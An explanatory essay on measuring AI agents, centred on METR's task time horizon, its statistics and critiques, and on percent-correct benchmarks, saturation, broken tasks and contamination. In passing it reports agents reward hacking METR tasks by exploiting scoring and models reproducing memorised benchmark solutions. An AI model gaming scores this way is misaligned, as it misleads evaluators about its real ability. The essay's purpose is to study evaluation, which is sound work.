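# Measuring the ability of AI agents: the task time horizon and its alternatives

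## Summary metrics and how the task time horizon is calculated

An AI agent is a language model given tools and run in a loop so it can carry out a task by itself. The model reads its instructions, issues a command, receives the result and chooses the next command, until it submits an answer or runs out of budget. Software called a scaffold supplies the tools and manages the loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Some models do better in one scaffold than in another, so a test result reflects both the model and the scaffold.

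Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might contain 200 programming problems, each with hidden tests that the agent's code has to pass. Running an agent on the benchmark produces a table of successes and failures. A summary metric reduces one or more such tables to a single number.

Compressing results into a single number discards information, but people still want the number, most obviously to compare models. The research institute Epoch AI publishes one such number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The order changes with the subject, and on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164.

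Forecasters extrapolate trends from measurements collected over time. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Within days Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts for AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to 2027.

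Safety rules can also depend on a summary metric. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR measured this acceleration using AECI, Anthropic's own composite of benchmark results. Because 1.9 is so close to the twofold threshold, the choice of metric could determine whether Anthropic has crossed it.

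The best-known summary metric for agents is the task time horizon. It is the task length, measured by how long humans take to complete the task, at which a statistical model predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Other summary metrics are calculated from different kinds of data.

- A percent-correct score is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model completes successfully.
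- A composite index is one number calculated from results on several benchmarks. The ECI is one, and Epoch AI fits it with item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together.
- A pairwise rating comes from judges who see two outputs and choose the better one, with the wins and losses converted into a score much like a chess player's Elo rating.
- Money earned is the income an agent makes, whether in a simulated business or on jobs that carry a price.
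- Work samples are deliverables of the kind a professional produces, which experts judge by professional standards. A related figure, the automation rate, is the share of paid projects in which the agent's work would be acceptable in place of the human's.
- A step count records how many steps or actions of a long task an agent completes.

### Timing the humans and running the agent

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) bases the time horizon on the idea that agents struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step. Task length should therefore capture much of what limits them. METR measures a task's length by timing how long people take to complete it.

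Those people are contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians who reanalysed METR's data, report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically receives about four human attempts.

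METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow contractor therefore distorts the result less. However, the successful times understate the difficulty of a task that half the people fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

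There is also an error in the other direction, because the contractors lack the background that an employee builds up on a project and so probably take longer than the employee would. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could complete in two hours.

To test an agent, METR tries the model on a small development set, picks a scaffold and fixes spurious failures, then runs the agent six independent times on every task in the main suite. Each run is scored as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, sets the pass mark at human performance. On the machine learning research tasks with a fixed rating of eight hours, an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for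 reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended, and rescore runs where necessary.

### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and an agent's success rate for every task. Success generally falls as human time rises, though unevenly, and METR draws a smooth S-shaped curve through the points by logistic regression. The method works with log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A 50% chance means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0; an 80% chance means odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.39. The model is a straight line:

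log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(human time)

Whenever the human time doubles, its log₂ rises by one, so the log-odds drop by b. The other parameter, a, shifts the whole curve towards shorter or longer tasks. A computer fits a and b separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the agent's actual record of successes and failures most probable.

METR groups closely related tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size (METR, 2026). A family of 16 tasks therefore has the same total weight as four unrelated tasks.

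The 50% horizon, h, lies where the log-odds are zero. That gives log₂(h) = a/b, or h = 2^(a/b). For any other success rate p, the same algebra gives:

horizon at success rate p = h · 2^(−L/b), where L is the log-odds of p

METR writes the equation with natural logarithms, so its published slopes (β) equal b divided by 0.693. A b of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 0.87.

If an agent has a two-hour horizon and b = 0.6, with time in hours, then a must also be 0.6, because log₂(2) is 1 and the log-odds must be zero at two hours. For an eight-hour task, log₂(8) is 3, so the log-odds are 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2. This gives odds of about 0.30 and a success rate of 0.30/1.30, or 23%. At the 80% horizon, the log-odds are 1.39. Solving 0.6 − 0.6 · log₂(t) = 1.39 gives t = 0.40 hours, or about 24 minutes.

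| Human time of task | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

The success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. The agent in the table fails more than a third of one-hour tasks and still completes nearly a quarter of eight-hour ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* therefore wrongly describes the metric as the longest task that a model can complete. The 50% is also an average across tasks of a given length, and the chance of success varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the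 rest.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ in reliability. With a steeper slope of b = 1, the two-hour agent would have an 80% horizon of 46 minutes instead of 24. The slope is also the more sensitive part of the fit, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the entire curve. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon in March 2026, by changing the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, it made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine and almost doubled the 80% horizon to over two hours.

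Giving all models the same slope avoids part of this problem, and in METR's tests a shared slope predicted results on held-out task families better than separate slopes did. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the improvement. They also dropped the assumption of a straight line, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. They estimate that moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

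A horizon needs a confidence interval, which is a range built by a procedure that would capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. METR builds its intervals by resampling: it draws task families at random from its suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve on each resampled dataset and measures the spread of the resulting horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, METR reported a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. This interval leaves out some uncertainty because the procedure treats the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the intervals widened by 14%. The doubling time of horizons was more robust, changing by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

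### The Time Horizon 1.1 suite

All of these numbers depend on which tasks METR includes. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which METR introduced in early 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families. HCAST, a collection of software tasks, contributes 157. Another 66 are SWAA tasks, short pieces of computer work, some of which take a person only seconds. The last five are machine learning research engineering tasks from RE-Bench. METR added 73 tasks to the earlier suite of 170. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or the task was easy to reward-hack.

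Most tasks in the suite involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, for example implementing a function or training a classifier. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. This makes them fair to both people and agents, but also better defined than most paid work. About 85% of the tasks are private, to reduce the chance that models were trained on the solutions.

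Experts estimated the human times for 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian, because METR had no usable measurements for them. Both the measurements and the estimates are rough. METR calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on this suite.

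Changing the tasks can change the apparent speed of progress. When METR moved to version 1.1, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR suspects that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the two suites would measure slightly different things.

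METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026; recounted in Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most human times in the new suite are estimates.

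### Two tests for a summary metric

A metric stops tracking progress when it saturates, meaning that scores are too close to the test's limit to distinguish between strong models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which leaves almost no room for a better model to show improvement on either. The time horizon formula has no such ceiling, but the estimate becomes unreliable once an agent succeeds on nearly all the tasks in the suite.

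A metric has predictive validity if its scores predict an outcome measured separately, such as time saved at work. A high score does not guarantee that a model will be useful at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their companies. At 80% success, the horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated those horizons from ECI scores, so some of the gap may come from the conversion rather than from METR's measurements.

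## The case for human time as the unit of difficulty

Most people can picture an hour of professional work, but a benchmark score of 70% means little to someone who has not seen the tasks, and an index rating of 166 means even less. A manager can guess how long a job would take a colleague and compare that with an agent's horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calls human time the most useful way to make benchmark performance intuitive, though Cotra works at METR and is not a neutral judge.

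Human time also puts models of very different ability on one scale. GPT-2, released in 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph. It would score zero on any test that challenged a 2025 model, and every later model would get full marks on a test easy enough for GPT-2. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that this makes ordinary benchmarks nearly useless for long-range forecasts, because nobody has yet built the tests that will challenge the models of 2035. METR's original tasks ranged from seconds to many hours in length, a ratio of about 10,000 to one, so the weakest and strongest models could be compared on the same scale.

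When METR first plotted the horizons in March 2025, it found that they had doubled about every seven months for six years. "We definitely weren't expecting it to be such a clear trend," Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, says in The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). Release dates are not used to fit the curves, so the method did not build in the trend.

A trend in hours can be extended to milestones that people recognise, such as a month of work, which METR counts as 167 hours. Going from one hour to 167 takes 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at seven months each, and METR's extrapolation reached month-long tasks around 2030. Large measurement errors move such a date only modestly. If every horizon were ten times too long, the milestone would slip by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa, who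 co-wrote the original paper, calls the slope and the 2030 date its most important numbers, ahead of any single model's horizon.

The seven-month doubling time is now out of date. In early 2026, Cotra noted that the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and guessed 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, leading models had reached a horizon of a working week. Two more doublings at the current pace would bring them to a working month by about the middle of 2027, about three years earlier than the original extrapolation.

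Longer extrapolations are much less reliable. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models to the data and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa gives an example from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. One of its parameters controls how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, and changing it moves the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

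The milestones also become vague. Most projects that take people months involve other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job independently. METR could not answer this from its tasks at that time, which were all self-contained and involved no back-and-forth with a human.

### Testing whether difficulty rises steadily with time

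Reading researchers had already tied ability to a unit outside the test. Nguyen and Fithian cite the Lexile scale, which scores both readers and texts. A text's score depends on features such as sentence length and word frequency, and a reader should understand about 75% of a text with the same score as their own. A teacher can therefore choose a suitable book without knowing anything about the reading test. The time horizon works similarly, with task length in place of text difficulty and 50% success in place of 75% comprehension. One practical advantage of Lexile is that a computer can analyse any text cheaply, whereas METR has to pay people to do its tasks.

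Nguyen and Fithian call the general technique "capability anchoring". An analyst first estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI from a table of successes and failures. The analyst then finds how difficulty changes with an outside measure, in this case human time. An AI's horizon is the human time at which the predicted difficulty gives the AI an even chance of success.

METR's straight-line formula treats equal multiples of human time as equal gains. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, ending with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. They compared two new statistical models with the shared-slope version of METR's curve, which METR had examined in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

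Their first model replaces the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces:

log-odds of success = a − b · f(log₂(human time))

The function f can curve but never decreases, and it is the same for all the AIs. METR had tried splines before, but they didn't improve its predictions. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each AI.

Their second model uses item response theory and gives every task its own hidden difficulty:

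difficulty = f(log₂(human time)) + family effect + task effect

The model now lets two one-hour tasks differ in difficulty and tasks from the same family resemble one another. It also allows for the similarity of repeated runs. If each run were an independent draw at the success rate that the standard curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. An agent usually succeeds on every run of a task or fails on every run, and the task's length only partly determines which.

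To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each model on four groups, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both new models beat the baseline on all 12. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the three models gave nearly the same curves.

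The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A model with a 15-minute horizon therefore has only slightly better success rates, at every task length, than one with a four-minute horizon, even though METR's chart shows almost two doublings between them. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so much of the apparent progress of the models just after it required only small improvements in success rates. A tenfold increase in horizon that crosses this range reflects less improvement than a tenfold increase elsewhere.

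Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's horizons, and their analysis supports it. They took the ability scores from their second model, which involve no conversion into minutes, and rescaled them to compare with METR's chart. The two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 (a perfect match would be 1). METR's published horizons matched these ability scores more closely than they matched the second model's own horizons. METR's chart is therefore a very good record of ability on its tasks, but its label in minutes is misleading over part of the range. A separate dispute is whether a step in ability means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this is not true of any measure of AI capability.

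The flat stretch does not affect comparisons between today's leading models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian analysed only tasks that take people up to about 30 hours, so they could not check a horizon of a working week. They see no reason why difficulty must keep rising with human time in the same way on longer tasks. If difficulty levels off again, horizons will rise sharply with little gain in ability, and if it steepens, horizons will stall while models keep improving.

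### Errors in the human times

All of this assumes the human times are accurate. When ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in them, doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons were much less certain. If METR's contractors as a group work faster or slower than the right pace by as much as individual contractors typically differ from one another, every horizon shifts up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a five-hour horizon could really be 2.2 or 11.5 hours.

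The trend holds because multiplying every task time by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace. A shift of that size matters little for forecasting the next few years but a great deal for deciding whether to give an agent a six-hour job.

An error that grows with task length would tilt the line, and Witkin (2026), in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's data contain such an error. METR's original paper used 286 successful human attempts on 97 tasks from the HCAST collection, around three per task. METR recruited the contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50–100 an hour plus bonuses. A contractor who took longer therefore earned more base pay, and only the fastest person on a task received the speed bonus. The contractors'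 lack of background also matters a great deal. When METR timed people on issues from its own codebase, its engineers were five to 18 times as fast as the contractors.

Witkin suspects that this kind of expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. If so, people who have it would finish the long tasks in much less time than METR recorded, and horizons have grown more slowly than METR reported. ErnestScribbler raises the opposite possibility, that stronger contractors took on the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short for a typical professional, and horizons would have grown faster than METR reported. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

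A rough calculation limits how much Witkin's version could change the growth trend. Task lengths with a range of 10,000 to one span 13.3 doublings. If METR overstated its longest tasks 18-fold and got its shortest ones exactly right, with the error growing evenly in between, about 4.2 of those doublings would be spurious. Growth would be substantially slower but still exponential, with the original doubling time lengthening from seven months to about ten.

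The recent acceleration is more vulnerable to errors in the time estimates, because an error confined to the longest tasks affects only the newest models. Kwa relays a warning from Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, that consistently misestimating the times of long tasks could distort the measured speed-up in 2025. METR had seen something similar on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, where horizons doubled faster than on METR's own tasks. METR attributed the difference to the annotators' time estimates.

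*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* removed every task whose human time was estimated rather than measured and found almost the same trend, still reaching month-long tasks before 2030. One explanation it gives is that AIs never succeeded on most of the removed tasks, so errors in their estimated lengths made no difference. But current agents succeed on much longer tasks than the models in that analysis did, so the same errors would now affect the trend.

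Witkin's conclusion that the graph "cannot be saved" goes too far. Witkin predicted enormous confidence intervals for the human times, but including that uncertainty widened the horizons' intervals only slightly. However, resampling cannot correct for an unrepresentative group of contractors, and Witkin's criticism of the absolute numbers holds up on that point.

### When long does not mean hard

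METR requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split among many people. A person might need 1,000 hours to solve 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems, but the last problem is no harder than the first, and METR would count them as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier attempts.

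The objection has more force outside METR's suite, where human time sometimes predicts success poorly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks and excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if the slope b was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At a slope of 0.25, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28. On METR's own tasks the slope is about 0.6, which gives a multiplier of 1.8. Nguyen and Fithian note that video understanding was one area where the relationship was weak. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR could not estimate a slope and assumed 0.6, so those horizons partly assume the relationship between human time and success that the objection questions.

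METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons across domains, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. In visual computer use, where an agent has to read and operate a screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Kwa puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a horizon in hours means little unless the kind of work is specified.

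In a comment on the essay at Transformer, Witkin argues that the other domains are not independent support, because annotators guessed many of the human times and AI companies train heavily for all of these benchmarks. If so, the trends could agree because they share the same errors.

Software has an exception as well. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices, which should roughly reflect the hours each job takes. But OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Kwa writes, "I still don't know why this is." Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time predicted AI success only weakly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. They point out that tasks may fall on a single scale of difficulty even when time is a poor guide to it. In robotics, for instance, some other property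 of a task might be a better measure.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR lists several ways its original tasks are easier than real work. They involve no other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. A single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. METR rated tasks of a minute or longer on 16 such "messiness" factors. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

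A raw success rate also depends on how long the tasks are, so the 30% figure does not isolate the effect of messiness. METR accepts that agents do worse on messier tasks, but it defends the trend because the original study found similar, though noisier, growth in subsets of the tasks. If that continues to hold, messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth.

Kwa explains that the problem is hard to fix because any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, and AI companies train their models extensively on such tasks. A benchmark that does not overstate real-world performance therefore needs gradable tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own. Benchmark builders also tend to choose tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two, which may bias the selection.

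Kwa also does not think a 50% horizon shows which jobs people can hand over to agents, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out. Passing an automatic test is also easier than satisfying a colleague. METR's *Notes* reports a March 2026 study in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' code changes that passed the tests.

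In its November 2026 update, METR tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored, and the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. The same update put the leading models' time horizon at about a working week, so these failures support the critics' view that a long horizon on clean tasks does not mean models can do equally long work that requires judgment.

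## The case for percent-correct scores

To calculate a time horizon, METR has to pay people to do its tasks and then fit a curve to the results. A percent-correct score needs only a set of tasks and a way of marking them. In the Terminal-Bench benchmark, for example, an agent types commands into a computer to do jobs such as configuring a network or analysing data. Epoch AI describes the benchmark's score as the percentage of tasks that a given model and scaffold solved, generally averaged over several runs.

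Percent-correct benchmarks don't require timing people, which saves the most money on long tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to do it. Each task in the first Terminal-Bench came with a set of tests and a human-verified solution, so anyone who downloads the tasks can recalculate a score.

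Percent-correct scores are also easy to audit because the arithmetic is simple. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems that counted towards the original Tier 4 score, which could cast doubt on its models' results. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* therefore reports separate scores for the two groups of problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen, for a total of 38%. If OpenAI's access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the 28 problems than on the other 20.

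Percent-correct scores are also simple to repair. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI regraded the saved answers to one, reran the stronger models on the other and adjusted the totals. Each problem was worth about two percentage points.

### Why late progress looks slow

A percent-correct score describes what happened on a test, and calculating it requires no assumption about the shape of a curve. The shape does matter when someone reads a series of scores as a trend.

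Suppose that every task on a test is equally hard and that success follows the same kind of logistic curve that METR uses. Ability can then be measured as the log-odds of success, and the score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability))

Each one-unit rise in ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.72. How much this raises the percent-correct score depends on the model's starting ability.

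| Ability | Score | Gain in points | Score if 10% of tasks are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | | 4% |
| −2 | 12% | 7 | 11% |
| −1 | 27% | 15 | 24% |
| 0 | 50% | 23 | 45% |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 66% |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 86% |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 88% |

When a model improves at a constant rate, its score rises quickly in the middle of the table and then almost stops rising. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which makes the rise more gradual, but scores still level off as the unsolved tasks run out.

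The measurement also gets less precise as scores approach 100%. On 41 equally hard problems, the standard error of the ability estimate is about 0.31 when the score is 50% and 0.72 when it is 95%. Converting scores to log-odds straightens the trend but cannot restore the lost precision, and a perfect score has infinite log-odds.

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, each condensing weeks of research into an answer that a program can check. Epoch AI warned that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% that autumn. GPT-5.4 Pro reached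 38% in early 2026. On a revised version, OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and, in September 2026, 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. By then, AI had solved every problem at least once, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

The rise from 38% to 83% was 45 percentage points and the rise from 83% to 97.6% was under 15, but each is about 2.1 on the ability scale. The second gain is fragile because 97.6% means 40 correct answers out of the revised version's 41 private problems. One more mistake would have cut Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on the ability scale by a third.

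### Broken tasks and wrong answer keys

Errors in a test can set a ceiling on scores well below 100%. The standard example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Lee reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The last column of the table shows how such a ceiling makes progress look even slower.

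SWE-bench Verified is harder to interpret. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent has to write a code change, and gets credit only if the change passes every hidden test. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, did not solve consistently. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of them had serious flaws. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue.

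That comes to 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading model was already close to that. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 on the ability scale if the maximum score is 100%, but about 1.25 if the maximum is 83.6%.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included information from the release notes for the finished software. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the problem statements, so they had all seen part of the benchmark in training. The small rise in the score could therefore have hidden rapid improvement in programming or come from memorization, and OpenAI stopped reporting the score.

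OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. If models failed all the broken tasks, none could score above about 70%, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of them. This is partly because some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

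Tasks can also break after release. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine relied on outside software or web resources that had since changed, and eight gave agents too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. In another task, the instructions specified one database language and the tests required a different one. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, scored 12.1% higher after the repairs with no change to the model, according to Terminal-Bench (2026).

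### Replacing the tasks

Defenders of percent-correct scores reply that builders can replace a saturated test, or keep it useful by adding harder tasks and removing easy ones. The Terminal-Bench team calls updating a benchmark this way a better strategy than building each one from scratch. The team removes a task as saturated once every model in the latest generation solves it in all five attempts.

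Most of the versions and task counts below come from Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. The record scores on version 2.0 come from Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2*, the scores on version 4.0 come from OpenAI, and the rest come from the Terminal-Bench team.

| Terminal-Bench version | Released | Tasks | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Record rose from 64.9% to 82.0% by April 2026 |
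| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Claude Fable 5: 83.8% |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | Claude Fable 5: 33.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 34.4% |
| 4.0 | By September 2026 | 66 | Claude Fable 5: 44.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 37.3%; GPT-6 Astra: 57.9% |

Harder tasks made differences between models visible again. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0. Part of this increase arises because the same difference in ability produces a smaller gap in scores when both models are near the maximum. If the difference in ability had stayed the same, Fable 5 would have scored about 27% on version 3.0 instead of 33.8%. The rest of the increase comes from the new tasks, which cover more kinds of work, or from chance.

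The drawback is that the scores no longer form a single series. Fable 5's score fell 50 points between May and July because the test changed, not because the model became less able. An analyst could try to join the versions by using models tested on both, but the conversion differs among the six models with published scores on versions 2.1 and 3.0. In log-odds, the drop ranges from 2.3 for Fable 5 to 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Any joined trend depends on assuming some common scale of ability, as composite indices do.

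Even maintenance of a benchmark can change the order of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.6 points ahead of Fable 5 on version 3.0 but 7.2 points behind on version 4.0, after the team removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, so some of the shift may come from how OpenAI ran the tests. Removing saturated tasks also lowers an agent's score even if the agent hasn't changed. An agent that solves 25 of 74 tasks scores 34%, but without two tasks that every model solves, it scores 23 out of 72, or 32%.

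FrontierMath had the same issue when Epoch AI revised it in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and seven removed ones in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old version, solving 18 of 48 problems. If it failed all 19 faulty problems, it solved 18 of the 29 sound ones, or 62%. Some of the apparent jump from 38% to 83% could therefore have come from the corrections.

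A replacement can also be too hard to separate the models. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. The AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so no answer key is needed. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Those four get the same score even though they may differ a great deal in ability.

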